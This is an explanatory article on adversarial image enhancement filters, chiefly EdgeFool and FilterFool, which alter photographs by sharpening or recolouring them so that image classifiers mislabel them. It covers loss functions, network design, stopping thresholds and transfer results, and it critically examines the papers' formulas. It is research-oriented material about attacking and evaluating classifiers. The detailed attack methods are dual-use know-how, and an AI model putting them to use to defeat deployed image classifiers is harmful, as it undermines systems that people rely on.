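# Adversarial image enhancement filters

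## Adversarial images and ordinary photo edits

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier, a program that labels photographs, gives the wrong label while people still see the same content. Most research on such images concerns faint noise. An adversarial enhancement filter instead alters the picture much as photo software does, by sharpening, brightening or recolouring it, and adjusts the edit until the label changes. In *EdgeFool*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) used the term for a filter that sharpens.

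In a simple example from *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) used an edge filter, a standard tool, to find the outlines in a photograph of an eagle, then used those outlines to alter the photograph. A person still sees an eagle, in a picture that someone seems to have retouched, but the classifier's label changes from "eagle" to "kite". The mistake is mild, because "kite" here means the bird of prey. The label comes from ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 labels that researchers use to train and test most of the classifiers in this field.

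### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of label i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all labels j, where zⱼ is the logit for label j. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the classifier's prediction is the label with the highest logit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives the eagle photograph a logit of 9.0 for "eagle", 8.2 for "kite", and less for every other label. It then rates "eagle" about 2.2 times as probable as "kite". To change the answer, an attacker has to close the gap of 0.8. The margin loss measures this gap as the logit of the original label minus the highest logit of any other label. If an edit lowers "eagle" to 8.1 and raises "kite" to 8.5, the margin loss falls from 0.8 to −0.4, and the negative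 sign means the attack has succeeded. Most of the filters in this field come from a program that lowers the margin loss while keeping the picture close to some ordinary edit.

The loss comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which compared seven formulas for the same job. The worst, cross-entropy, needed about three times as much distortion as the best. Engineers normally use cross-entropy to train classifiers, and earlier attacks had borrowed it. To explain the gap, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version. Along that line, the logit of the new label changes almost linearly, while the label's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. A search based on probabilities therefore has almost no slope to follow at first and far too steep a slope soon afterwards.

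Carlini and Wagner wrote their formula for a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack accepts any label except the original one. The formula is easy to convert, since the two versions in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for testing classifiers, differ in only one term. Targeted attacks usually need larger distortions and more computing time. Nearly all the enhancement filters are untargeted, which makes their success easier to achieve but less impressive. For example, ImageNet has labels for 130 breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack that changes the label from one breed to another counts as a full success.

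To lower the margin loss, an attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel value. The gradient provides this, because it gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each value changes. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and internal parameters and can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. One way to estimate the gradient is then to raise and lower a single pixel value slightly and compare the two outputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a complete estimate takes about 300,000 queries, and Warnecke and Rieck point out that a real service may refuse so many. The other way is to build the adversarial image on a classifier the attacker has, called the source classifier, and hope that it also works on the target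 classifier. Researchers therefore report two numbers. The success rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes on the source classifier, and the transfer rate is the same share on a different classifier.

### From faint noise to visible edits

The older attacks are norm-bounded, meaning they limit or minimise the size of the pixel change as measured by a norm. The three common norms are L0, which counts the altered pixels; L2, which is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images; and L∞, which is the largest change to any single value. Researchers usually compare enhancement filters with four norm-bounded attacks.

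The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial one and ∇J the gradient of the classifier's loss. In the best-known example, the classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon when ε is one level out of 255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change is enough. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, and every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight, the score rises by ε·m·n. Each shift is too small to see, but the total rise can be large because n is very large.

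The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this step several times, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no value differs from the original by more than ε. DeepFool treats the boundaries between labels as flat and takes the shortest step to the nearest one. Because the real boundaries curve, it repeats this process until the label changes. It is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, although the changes reported in *DeepFool* (2015) are very small. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the logit formula described above. It then searches for the smallest c that still produces the wrong label, which makes it slow but precise.

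These attacks succeed almost every time on the source classifier, but their noise tends to be high-frequency, meaning it varies sharply from one pixel to the next, and much everyday image processing removes that kind of variation. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and JPEG compression drops fine detail to save space. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020), the paper that introduced the FilterFool attack, reports that heavy JPEG compression reduced BIM's success rate on ResNet50, a 50-layer network, from 100% to 38.1%. The compression itself probably caused some of the remaining errors. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019) found that moderate JPEG compression repaired many adversarial images and had little effect on normal ones, but that heavy compression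 made the classifiers mislabel more normal images.

The same noise often fails on other classifiers. In the EdgeFool experiments, Carlini-Wagner images made for the 18-layer network ResNet18 fooled it more than 99% of the time, but they fooled ResNet50 4% of the time and AlexNet, a much older and simpler network, 2% of the time. In the FilterFool paper, DeepFool images made for ResNet50 fooled it 98.3% of the time, but they fooled ResNet18 7.1% of the time and AlexNet 1.8% of the time.

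Shamsabadi and colleagues blame the poor transfer on the limit on the size of the change, but their results support only a narrower claim. A version of FGSM aimed at the least likely label is also norm-bounded, yet it transferred from ResNet50 to ResNet18 at 48.3% and to AlexNet at 41.4%. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their images end up barely across one classifier's boundary and can easily fall short of another's. All of these figures come from networks that were already several years old in 2020.

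Still, the two weaknesses gave researchers a reason to try unrestricted attacks, which allow large pixel changes as long as the image still looks acceptable to people. A change that spreads smoothly over whole regions survives a median filter or JPEG compression better than speckled noise does. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *SCOOTER*. Engineers can train a classifier to resist changes below a given norm, or even prove that it does, but these protections don't cover large edits.

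Unrestricted attacks have no numerical limit that guarantees how the picture will look. An early example, Hosseini and Poovendran's SemanticAdv, tries up to 1,000 random shifts in the hue and saturation of the whole image until the label changes, and it can give skin or sky colours that nobody would choose. Enhancement filters address this problem by allowing the picture to look edited, as long as the edits resemble those people ordinarily make.

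### The ordinary edits

Sharpening begins, oddly, with smoothing. A plain blur replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood and smears outlines along with texture. An edge-preserving smoother flattens the texture inside a region and leaves the strong outlines where they are. The smoothed picture is the structure layer. Subtract it from the original, and what remains is the detail layer: grain, fur, fabric, small wrinkles. To sharpen, the software adds the detail layer back to the original, multiplied by a strength α:

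sharpened image = original + α · detail

In a row of pixels on a grey wall that alternates between 100 and 104, the structure layer is a flat 102 and the details are −2 and +2. With α = 5, the row alternates between 90 and 114, six times the original contrast, while the outline between the wall and a white door stays in place. A cruder method skips the layers and slides a small grid of numbers, called a kernel, across the picture. Neither operation is an attack in itself. Researchers have also used sharpening to train more robust classifiers and to clean up adversarial images, according to the review of earlier work in *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026).

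Gamma correction changes brightness by scaling each pixel value to between 0 and 1, raising it to the power 1/γ and scaling it back. In the FilterFool paper's convention, a γ below 1 darkens the image and a γ above 1 brightens it. For example, a tan pixel might have red 200, green 120 and blue 60 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If γ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. Red scales to 200/255 = 0.784, which squares to 0.615, or 157 on the original scale. Green goes from 0.471 to 0.221, or 56, and blue from 0.235 to 0.055, or 14.

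| Setting | Red | Green | Blue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 120 | 60 | tan |
| γ = 0.5 | 157 | 56 | 14 | dark reddish brown |
| γ = 5 | 243 | 219 | 191 | pale cream |

The green value has changed by 64 levels, compared with one level in the panda example. This would be an enormous attack under an L∞ limit, but a person would just see a darker photograph.

A log transformation works similarly, spreading out the dark values and squeezing the bright ones together to make detail in the shadows easier to see. Both operations are special cases of a colour curve, a rule that assigns an output value to each input value across the whole picture. Photo software lets users adjust such a curve by hand. An attacker can build one from short straight segments and use an optimiser to set the slope of each segment.

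Darkening the pixel in the gamma example also shifted its colour, because red went from 3.3 times as strong as blue to 11 times as strong. Some attacks avoid this by working in the Lab colour space, which describes a pixel by its lightness L, from 0 to 100, and two colour values, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). EdgeFool converts the picture to Lab, sharpens only L and converts the result back to red, green and blue. Its pictures keep natural colours, which SemanticAdv's often lose.

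### Three claims and a baseline

Papers on adversarial enhancement filters typically claim that the filtered images fool the source classifier, look like ordinary edits, and fool other classifiers. These claims are independent. A filter can have a 100% success rate on the source classifier yet fool almost no others, or it can transfer well to other classifiers because it distorts the image too much to pass as an ordinary edit.

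Each claim also needs a comparison with the plain filter, the same enhancement applied without trying to fool the classifier, because plain filters cause errors too. Shamsabadi and colleagues applied four plain filters to 3,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often ResNet50's label changed.

| Plain filter | Labels changed on ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Log transformation | 6% |
| Non-linear detail enhancement | 29% |
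| Gamma correction, γ = 5 | 39% |
| Linear detail enhancement, α = 5 | 51% |

The adversarial log filter changed the label of every image, and nearly all of that success is due to the attack. If an adversarial sharpener at α = 5 also changed every label, only 49 percentage points would be due to the attack, because strong sharpening alone accounts for the other 51. A changed label may also be correct, since ResNet50 labelled only 72.6% of the unedited photographs correctly and an edit can replace a wrong label with the right one.

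Transfer results must be compared with the plain filter's error rate on the second classifier, which may be much higher than on the source if the second classifier is weaker. AlexNet, for example, classified only 51.7% of the same unedited photographs correctly. For appearance, the natural test is to compare the adversarial picture with the plain-filtered one. If no difference is visible, the attack has imitated the filter faithfully, but judging whether anyone would want a photograph sharpened at α = 5 requires a comparison with the original.

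## How EdgeFool turns edge-preserving sharpening into an attack

EdgeFool sharpens a photograph by boosting its detail layer, as ordinary software does, but it uses a small neural network to produce the structure layer. The attacker trains this network until the sharpened photograph gets a new label. Shamsabadi and colleagues adjust the network's weights rather than the pixels directly, so every change to the picture has to pass through the sharpening step.

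One round of training goes as follows:

1. The network takes in the photograph and outputs a structure layer.
2. The program subtracts the structure layer from the photograph, which leaves the detail layer.
3. Two S-shaped curves rescale the layers, on the lightness channel only, and the program adds the results.
4. The program restores the photograph's original colour values and converts the picture back to red, green and blue.
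5. The source classifier labels the picture. The program computes the margin loss, and also measures how far the structure layer is from a reference image.
6. Adam, a standard optimiser, changes the network's weights to lower the two losses together.

### The reference image

The reference comes from l0 gradient smoothing, an edge-preserving filter from 2011. The filter looks for a picture that stays close to the original but has as few changes between neighbouring pixels as possible. It minimises

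Σ(S − I)² + λ · (number of places where neighbouring pixels of S differ)

where I is the original, S is the smoothed picture and λ sets the price of each change.

Suppose a row of eight pixels crosses from a grey wall to a white door, with values 100, 104, 100, 104, 220, 220, 220 and 220. Neighbouring values differ in four places. Flattening the wall to 102 removes three of these differences and adds 16 to the squared error, so it lowers the objective when λ is above about 5.3. Removing the door's outline as well would mean flattening the whole row to 161, which adds another 27,848 to the squared error. The filter therefore removes the texture and keeps the outline for any λ between about 5.3 and 27,848.

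The filter counts steps and ignores their height, so strong outlines survive, but it can create false edges where brightness changes gradually. Suppose a strip of sky brightens evenly from 100 to 107 over eight pixels, in seven steps. With λ = 10, the optimal result is two flat halves, at 101.5 and 105.5, with a false edge between them. *Image Smoothing via Unsupervised Learning* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows false edges of this kind in a photograph of clouds. The filter also makes major edges steeper, according to the supplement to *Fast End-to-End Trainable Guided Filter*.

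The reference stays the same throughout training, so the program needs to compute it only once per photograph.

### The network

The network's design comes from the guided-filter paper. In an extended version of that paper, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) trained such networks to imitate five image-processing operations, including l0 smoothing. EdgeFool's network has eight convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights across its input and outputs a stack of new images, called feature maps.

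| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel size | 3×3 | 3×3 | 3×3 | 3×3 | 3×3 | 3×3 | 3×3 | 1×1 |
| Maps produced | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Dilation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The three maps from the last layer are the colour channels of the structure layer. After each of the first seven layers, the program normalises the values and applies a leaky ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones.

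Dilation is the spacing between the points that a kernel samples. At a dilation of 8, a 3×3 kernel samples nine points spaced eight pixels apart. Chen, Xu and Koltun (2017) used dilation in *Fast Image Processing with Fully-Convolutional Networks* so that each output pixel could depend on a large area of the image without reducing the image's resolution. With EdgeFool's settings, each output pixel depends on a 129×129-pixel window of the 224×224 image. A smoother needs a window this wide to distinguish an object's outline from fine texture, such as a thread in fabric.

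EdgeFool adjusts about 32,000 kernel weights, whereas an attack that sets every pixel separately adjusts 150,528 values. EdgeFool also applies the same kernels to every part of the image. This probably favours changes that follow edges and textures over isolated speckles, although Shamsabadi and colleagues did not test this.

Engineers usually train a smoothing network on many photographs (Wu and colleagues used 2,500) and then reuse it. EdgeFool's training ends when one particular photograph has a new label, so the attacker has to train the network separately for each photograph. The EdgeFool paper does not specify whether the weights restart from random values each time or carry over from the previous photograph.

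Fan and colleagues fitted their own smoothing network to a single image. It behaved much like a conventional optimiser working on that image and reached a much lower loss than the same network trained on a large collection, but it also reproduced flaws in its target. When they applied one smoothing rule to the left half of the image and another to the right, a clear line appeared between the halves, which did not happen with the network trained on many images. A network fitted to one photograph may likewise copy the false edges in EdgeFool's reference.

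### Boosting the details

EdgeFool works out the new lightness of each pixel from its structure value S and its detail value D, on the Lab scale from 0 to 100:

new lightness = 56 + 100 · f((S − 56)/100, 1) + 100 · f(D/100, 15)

f(x, v) = 1/(1 + e^(−vx)) − 0.5

The function f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, shifted down so that it passes through zero. Its midpoint for the structure layer is 56, and its slope is 1 for the structure layer and 15 for the detail layer.

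For a detail value of 2, the exponent uses 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, which gives f = 0.0744 and a new value of about 7.4. Near zero, the curve multiplies its input by a quarter of the slope, so small details grow by a factor of 15/4 = 3.75. Larger details grow by smaller factors, with 10 becoming 31.8 and 20 becoming 45.3, and no detail can exceed 50. In the 2008 paper *Edge-Preserving Decompositions for Multi-Scale Tone and Detail Manipulation*, Farbman, Fattal and colleagues used the same kind of curve in a photo-editing tool to avoid hard clipping, where strongly boosted details hit the limits of the scale and turn flat black or white.

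The structure layer has a slope of 1, so the curve shrinks its distances from 56 to about a quarter. A structure value of 70 becomes 59.5. Across the full range, the effect on tone is drastic:

| Structure value | Result of the printed formula | Result with a normalised curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 42.4 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| 56 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 70 | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| 100 (white) | 66.8 | 100.2 |

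Taken literally, the printed formula turns both black and white into shades of grey, so the photograph would look foggy. The formula is probably missing a scaling factor. Farbman and colleagues describe their sigmoid as "appropriately shifted and normalized", but EdgeFool's printed formula has only the shift (−0.5) and no normalisation.

Farbman and colleagues do not give their factor. The last column of the table uses one natural choice, which scales the curve so that an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. The factor is then about 4.08 for the structure layer and about 1.001 for the details. As a sharpener should, the scaled version leaves the structure almost unchanged and amplifies the details, with a detail value of 2 still becoming about 7.5.

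EdgeFool credits the curve and its three settings to Fan and colleagues, but the main text of that paper describes the boosting only in words, without giving the curve or the settings. Since Shamsabadi and colleagues present their pictures as natural-looking, their experiments probably used some normalisation. Rebuilding EdgeFool from the printed formula alone would likely produce washed-out pictures.

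Because the attack leaves the a and b values unchanged, it cannot assign new colours, but the perceived colours can still change. Farbman and colleagues' tool also adjusted only lightness, and they noticed that strong adjustments significantly changed the perceived colour.

### How a smoothing error becomes an attack

Let G be the lightness of the reference image and e the network's error, so that the learned structure layer is G + e. The detail layer is whatever remains of the original I, namely I − G − e. Adding the two layers without boosting gives

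(G + e) + (I − G − e) = I

and the error cancels, however large it is. An unboosted sum could never fool the classifier, because it always returns the original photograph.

Boosting breaks this cancellation. If small structure differences change by a factor t and small details by a factor b, the final picture differs from the plain filter's result by about (t − b) · e, where e is the network's error in the structure layer. In the printed formula, t is 0.25 and b is 3.75, so where the network makes the structure layer one point too bright, the final pixel comes out 3.5 points too dark. With the normalised curve, t is about 1.0 and the pixel comes out about 2.7 points too dark.

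The attack uses this error. The margin loss depends on every pixel of the finished picture. Each step from the network to the classifier is differentiable, so one backward pass through the classifier, the colour conversion, the two curves and the subtraction gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The optimiser then changes the weights so that the errors fall where they lower the margin loss most.

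Photo-editing researchers know that the same amplification can cause ugly artefacts. Suppose an out-of-focus edge has lightness values of 40, 50, 70 and 80, and a smoother sharpens it to 40, 40, 80 and 80. The detail layer is then 0, +10, −10 and 0. Boosting changes +10 and −10 to +31.8 and −31.8, and with the tone otherwise unchanged, the edge becomes about 40, 72, 48 and 80. Brightness now rises, falls and rises again across a transition that was smooth. Farbman and colleagues call this a gradient reversal. A smoother that blurs an edge causes the opposite problem, a halo, with a dark line on one side of the edge and a bright line on the other.

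L0 smoothing is prone to gradient reversals because it steepens edges. Fan and colleagues found conspicuous reversals after using it to enhance detail, and they warned that even slight over-sharpening in the smoothed image is very likely to cause them. EdgeFool's pictures may therefore contain artefacts that the smoother would produce even without an attack. A viewer who notices a strange line beside an edge cannot easily tell whether the smoother or the attack caused it.

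### The combined loss and the stopping rule

The network has to imitate the reference and fool the classifier at the same time, so the optimiser lowers a weighted sum:

total loss = 10 · smoothing loss + margin loss

The smoothing loss is the squared difference between the network's structure layer and the reference. Training stops when the label has changed and the smoothing loss is below 0.0005.

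The second condition keeps training going until the network separates structure from detail reasonably well. A changed label alone would be a poor stopping rule. If the network starts from random weights, its first structure layers look little like the photograph, and boosting the difference between the two damages the picture so badly that any classifier might mislabel it.

How strict the threshold is depends on whether the smoothing loss is a sum or an average. The printed formula sums over all the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a sum below 0.0005 would require a typical error of less than a fiftieth of one brightness level out of 255, which is implausibly exact for such a small network. If the loss is an average instead, as is common in software, the typical error can reach √0.0005 ≈ 0.022, or 5.7 levels.

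Results from Wu and colleagues make the second reading more plausible. In their tests, a network of the same family, trained to imitate l0 smoothing, had a mean squared error of 27 on the 0 to 255 scale. EdgeFool's threshold, read as an average, is 32.5 on that scale. Wu and colleagues also found a mean squared difference of only 73 between untouched photographs and their l0-smoothed versions. This means that l0 smoothing typically changed a pixel value by about 8.5 levels, while EdgeFool would tolerate a typical error of 5.7. The comparison is rough because their photographs were different and larger, but it suggests that the permitted error may be about two thirds as large as the detail the smoother should remove. Because that error is amplified about three times, the attack has a lot of room to change the image.

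An average also doesn't limit the error in any one region. An error of about 25 levels over a twentieth of the picture, with none elsewhere, would be right at the threshold, and boosting could make it plainly visible.

The weight of 10 does little to prevent such errors late in training. At the threshold, the smoothing term adds 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 to the total loss, whereas the margin loss is a difference between logits and can easily be hundreds of times larger. Lowering the margin loss by 0.01 would outweigh an increase in the smoothing loss from 0.0005 to just under 0.0015. The margin loss as printed also has no lower limit, so further changes can keep lowering it after the label has switched. The structure layer stays close to the reference more because of the threshold than because of the weight.

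### The experiments

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested EdgeFool on two sets of 3,000 photographs each. The first has three randomly chosen ImageNet validation images for each of the 1,000 labels. The second, Private-Places365, covers 60 kinds of scene that its makers consider privacy-sensitive, and its classifiers name the type of place instead of an object. The source classifiers were AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet18 and ResNet50, both published in 2016.

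For comparison, the researchers ran six earlier attacks on the same photographs: two versions of FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, SemanticAdv and SparseFool, which makes large changes to a few pixels. They used the original code for some and wrote their own versions of others, including SemanticAdv, which they ported to another software library.

EdgeFool's success rate on ResNet50 was above 99%, compared with 93% for SemanticAdv. The method nearly guarantees such a high rate because training ends only once the source classifier has changed its label, so the rate mostly reflects how often training finished. The paper's case for EdgeFool rests more on transfer, since 52% of the images made for ResNet50 also fooled AlexNet, and on detection, since simple clean-up filters exposed fewer of its images than of those from norm-bounded attacks.

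The comparison also omits the plain filter, so it doesn't show how many labels sharpening alone would have changed. In the FilterFool paper, plain non-linear detail enhancement changed 29% of ResNet50's labels. If EdgeFool's sharpening is about as strong, the attack accounts for roughly 70 percentage points of EdgeFool's success rate.

Shamsabadi and colleagues offered example images and their own description of them as evidence that the pictures look like ordinary enhancements. They left a formal evaluation by human viewers and tests on other classifiers and datasets to future work.

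## How FilterFool learns to imitate a chosen filter

EdgeFool can only sharpen, because the sharpening curves are built into the program. In its successor, FilterFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues removed the curves and trained the network to imitate the output of whatever filter the attacker chooses. They also replaced the margin loss with one that favours labels for a different kind of object, so that a picture of a collie is classified as a spatula or a peacock instead of another breed of dog.

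### Learning the change itself

The attacker first runs an ordinary filter on the photograph and subtracts the original from the result to get the target change. In the earlier gamma example, a tan pixel went from red 200, green 120 and blue 60 to 157, 56 and 14, so its target change is −43, −64 and −46.

The network has the same eight-layer design as EdgeFool's network, but it outputs a change for every pixel instead of a structure layer. The program adds this change to the photograph and passes the sum to the classifier. If the network outputs −41, −66 and −45 for the tan pixel, the finished values are 159, 54 and 15. These are within two levels of the plain filter's result, and a viewer would see practically the same dark reddish brown. Across the whole picture, small differences like these can together change the classifier's label, as in the panda example.

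An error in FilterFool's network output reaches the finished picture at its original size, whereas EdgeFool's boosting amplifies it about three times. FilterFool's loss therefore measures how far the finished picture is from the plain-filtered one, which is the difference the attacker cares about.

The filter runs only once, before training starts, and the gradient never passes through it, so it can be any program that returns an edited picture, even a phone app preset whose workings the attacker doesn't know. However, FilterFool lacks EdgeFool's safeguard of copying the colour values a and b from the original. Its network changes red, green and blue directly, and only the loss keeps the colours close to the target.

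### The structure loss

The part of the loss that keeps the network close to the filter has two terms:

structure loss = squared error + 0.01 · (1 − SSIM)

Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. Here both terms compare the network's change with the target change, not the two finished images.

Comparing the changes to the photograph instead of the finished pictures makes no difference to the squared error, because the original photograph cancels out, but it matters a lot for SSIM. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 levels for the photograph's values, 8.5 for the filter's change and 5 for an unrelated error made by the network. Without the constants that stabilise the formula, the SSIM is about 0.995 for the finished pictures but about 0.85 for the changes, because the photograph's own contrast hides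 most of the error in the finished pictures.

Shamsabadi and colleagues added SSIM because squared error alone can leave artefacts in untextured regions. They took this point from *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* (2015), in which Zhao, Gallo and colleagues trained the same network with different losses to clean up noisy camera data. With squared error, the network removed most of the noise but left visible blotches in flat areas such as sky.

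Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones. An error of 20 levels in one pixel adds 400 to the total, and so does an error of 2 levels in each of 100 pixels. The total is the same wherever in the image those 100 pixels are. Nobody would notice the small errors in grass, but in a clear sky they can form a visible blotch, because the eye is more sensitive to slight changes in brightness and colour where there is no texture.

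Zhao and colleagues found that SSIM barely changes when all pixel values shift uniformly, so a network trained on SSIM alone can change the brightness or dull the colours. To preserve both, they combined a multi-scale version of SSIM with the absolute error. In FilterFool, the squared error serves the same purpose.

FilterFool's printed formula may not provide the benefit that Zhao and colleagues described. They computed SSIM in a small window around each pixel, so that the score reflected local structure. The FilterFool formula uses a single mean and standard deviation for each change over the whole image. These statistics, together with the covariance of the two changes, also determine the mean squared error. An error unrelated to the filter's change therefore gets the same score in a clear sky as in grass. Unlike the mean squared error, this SSIM measures the error relative to the size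 of the filter's change, but it cannot single out flat regions. The experiments may have used a windowed version instead.

### Four filters and a stopping rule

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested four target filters: linear detail enhancement, non-linear detail enhancement, log transformation and gamma correction. Linear detail enhancement is ordinary sharpening at strength α, with l0 smoothing to separate the layers. Non-linear detail enhancement uses EdgeFool's S-shaped curves with the same settings. The researchers varied α and γ between 0.1 and 10, and used α = 1 and γ = 0.5 for most comparisons.

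Training stops when the classifier has changed its label and the structure loss is below a threshold, or after 3,000 iterations. The researchers set the thresholds by trial, so that the pictures resembled the plain filter's output.

| Target filter | Threshold | Typical error allowed, if the loss is an average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detail enhancement | 0.04 | 51 levels |
| Non-linear detail enhancement | 0.04 | 51 levels |
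| Log transformation | 0.003 | 14 levels |
| Gamma correction | 0.0005 | 5.7 levels |

The last column is the square root of the threshold, with the SSIM term left out, converted to the 0 to 255 scale. As with EdgeFool, the printed formula uses a sum, but an average is more plausible.

If the loss is an average, the threshold of 0.04 for detail enhancement is so loose that a network could meet it without sharpening at all. At α = 1, the target change is the detail layer, which was typically about 8.5 levels in the photographs that Wu and colleagues smoothed. A network that left the photograph untouched would then have a squared error of about 0.001. The SSIM term could add at most 0.01, so the total would still be far below 0.04.

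The published pictures are much closer to their targets than the threshold requires. The SSIM between the two changes averages at least 0.96 for every filter. Either the optimiser went well past the threshold or the program computes the loss on a different scale. Anyone rebuilding the attack should check the public code, smartcameras' *FilterFool*, which includes every target except linear detail enhancement.

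The limit of 3,000 iterations rarely stopped FilterFool from changing a label. On ResNet50, it changed every label with three of the filters and 99.9% of them with gamma correction, which leaves about three failures in 3,000 photographs.

### The semantic loss

A margin loss is negative as soon as any other label wins, even a near-synonym such as "television" for "screen". To demand a larger mistake, Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups and defined success as a label from a different group. They call this semantic success. Their loss is

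semantic loss = sum of the positive logits in the original group − highest logit outside it

Reducing this loss lowers every positive logit in the group and raises the highest logit outside it. The loss leaves out negative logits in the group because their labels are unlikely to be the top prediction.

Suppose, with invented logits, that a classifier has only three labels, two for dogs and one for a vehicle:

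| Picture | Shetland sheepdog | Collie | Sports car | Margin loss | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Edit A | 10.5 | 11 | 3 | −0.5 | 18.5 |
| Edit B | 4 | 3 | 8 | −4 | −1 |

Edit A changes the predicted label from "Shetland sheepdog" to "collie". This makes the margin loss negative, so an attack that uses that loss can stop. The semantic loss hardly changes, because the 1.5 drop in the score for "Shetland sheepdog" is mostly offset by the rise of 1 for "collie". Only edit B, which lowers the scores for both dogs and raises the score for the car, changes the semantic loss much.

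The two losses also favor different changes from the start. For the original picture, the margin loss decreases when the logit for "Shetland sheepdog" falls and the logit for "collie", the runner-up, rises. The semantic loss decreases when both of those logits fall and the logit for "sports car" rises.

A negative semantic loss guarantees success, because if the best outside logit exceeds the sum of all the positive logits in the group, it also exceeds each of them. But an attack can also succeed when the loss is positive. With logits of 7 and 6 for the dogs and 8 for the car, the label is "sports car" but the loss is +5. The program therefore has to check the label rather than the sign of the loss.

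The semantic loss can also fall when the attack makes no progress. Subtracting 2 from all three original logits gives 10, 8 and 1, which lowers the semantic loss from 19 to 17 but leaves the probabilities and the margin loss unchanged. With 130 dog labels in ImageNet, the optimiser could reduce the semantic loss much further by lowering every logit together. FilterFool's high success rates suggest that this rarely prevents the attack from succeeding, but it may waste some iterations.

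FilterFool gives its structure loss and semantic loss equal weight, whereas EdgeFool multiplies its smoothing loss by 10. Since logits are often in the tens and the structure loss is a small fraction of 1, the semantic loss dominates the total until it levels off.

One of the published examples is a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog. ResNet50's five most probable labels for the original were all dogs: Shetland sheepdog, collie, German shepherd, Pembroke and Australian terrier. After FilterFool's three edits, the lists were:

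- Non-linear detail enhancement: peacock, tarantula, window screen, wallaby, trash can
- Linear detail enhancement: spatula, cleaver, shovel, hammer, hatchet
- Log transformation: mask, binoculars, sunscreen, koala, sunglasses

Shamsabadi and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced the top label. In the original, ResNet50 relied on the dog's head. In the edited versions, the face mattered less or the classifier relied on another part of the picture.

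### How often the label leaves its group

EdgeFool looks much less successful by this standard. In the FilterFool comparison, it changed 98.1% of ResNet50's labels but moved only 37.4% of the photographs into a different group, so about 62% of the changed labels stayed within the same group.

Dogs are the extreme case. EdgeFool attacked 390 dog photographs, and 351 still had a dog label afterwards. Shamsabadi and colleagues say all 351 were mistaken for another breed, although a few may have kept their original label, since EdgeFool occasionally fails. If the new labels were random, only about 13% would be dog breeds, because 129 of the other 999 labels are breeds.

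FilterFool with non-linear detail enhancement left none of the 390 images with a dog label. It moved 83 to other mammals, 54 to devices and 4 to vehicles, and spread the rest over the remaining groups.

The researchers also ran FilterFool with the margin loss in place of the semantic loss, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the new network output. With the same filter, 363 of the 390 dog photographs kept a dog label. Based on their counts, the semantic success rate across all 3,000 photographs was 37.9%, almost the same as EdgeFool's. The improvement to 100% therefore comes from the semantic loss. The plain filter moved about 13% of the photographs to another group.

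| Attack on ResNet50 | Label in a different group | Correct label ranked first | Correct label in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFool | 35.8% | 11.5% | 69.3% |
| EdgeFool | 37.4% | 8.5% | 84.0% |
| FilterFool, margin loss | 37.9% | 8.5% | 81.4% |
| BIM, aimed at the least likely label | 96.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| FilterFool, semantic loss | 100% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Both versions of FilterFool in the table use non-linear detail enhancement.

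Top-five accuracy, shown in the last column, matters for any system that uses more than one label, such as a photo search that stores several tags for each picture. EdgeFool nearly always removes the correct label from first place but usually leaves it in the top five. It lowers top-five accuracy only from 90.6% to 84.0%, so a search for the correct tag would still find most of the photographs. After FilterFool, the same search would find 2.6% of them. The pattern is similar on AlexNet, where top-five accuracy is 75.3% for the originals, 61.3% after EdgeFool and 1.2% after FilterFool.

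FilterFool also succeeds more often than DeepFool when the original label has to fall further down the classifier's ranking. DeepFool's success rate on ResNet50 drops from 98% to 35% when the original label has to leave the top five rather than just first place. FilterFool's is still 73% when the label has to leave the top hundred.

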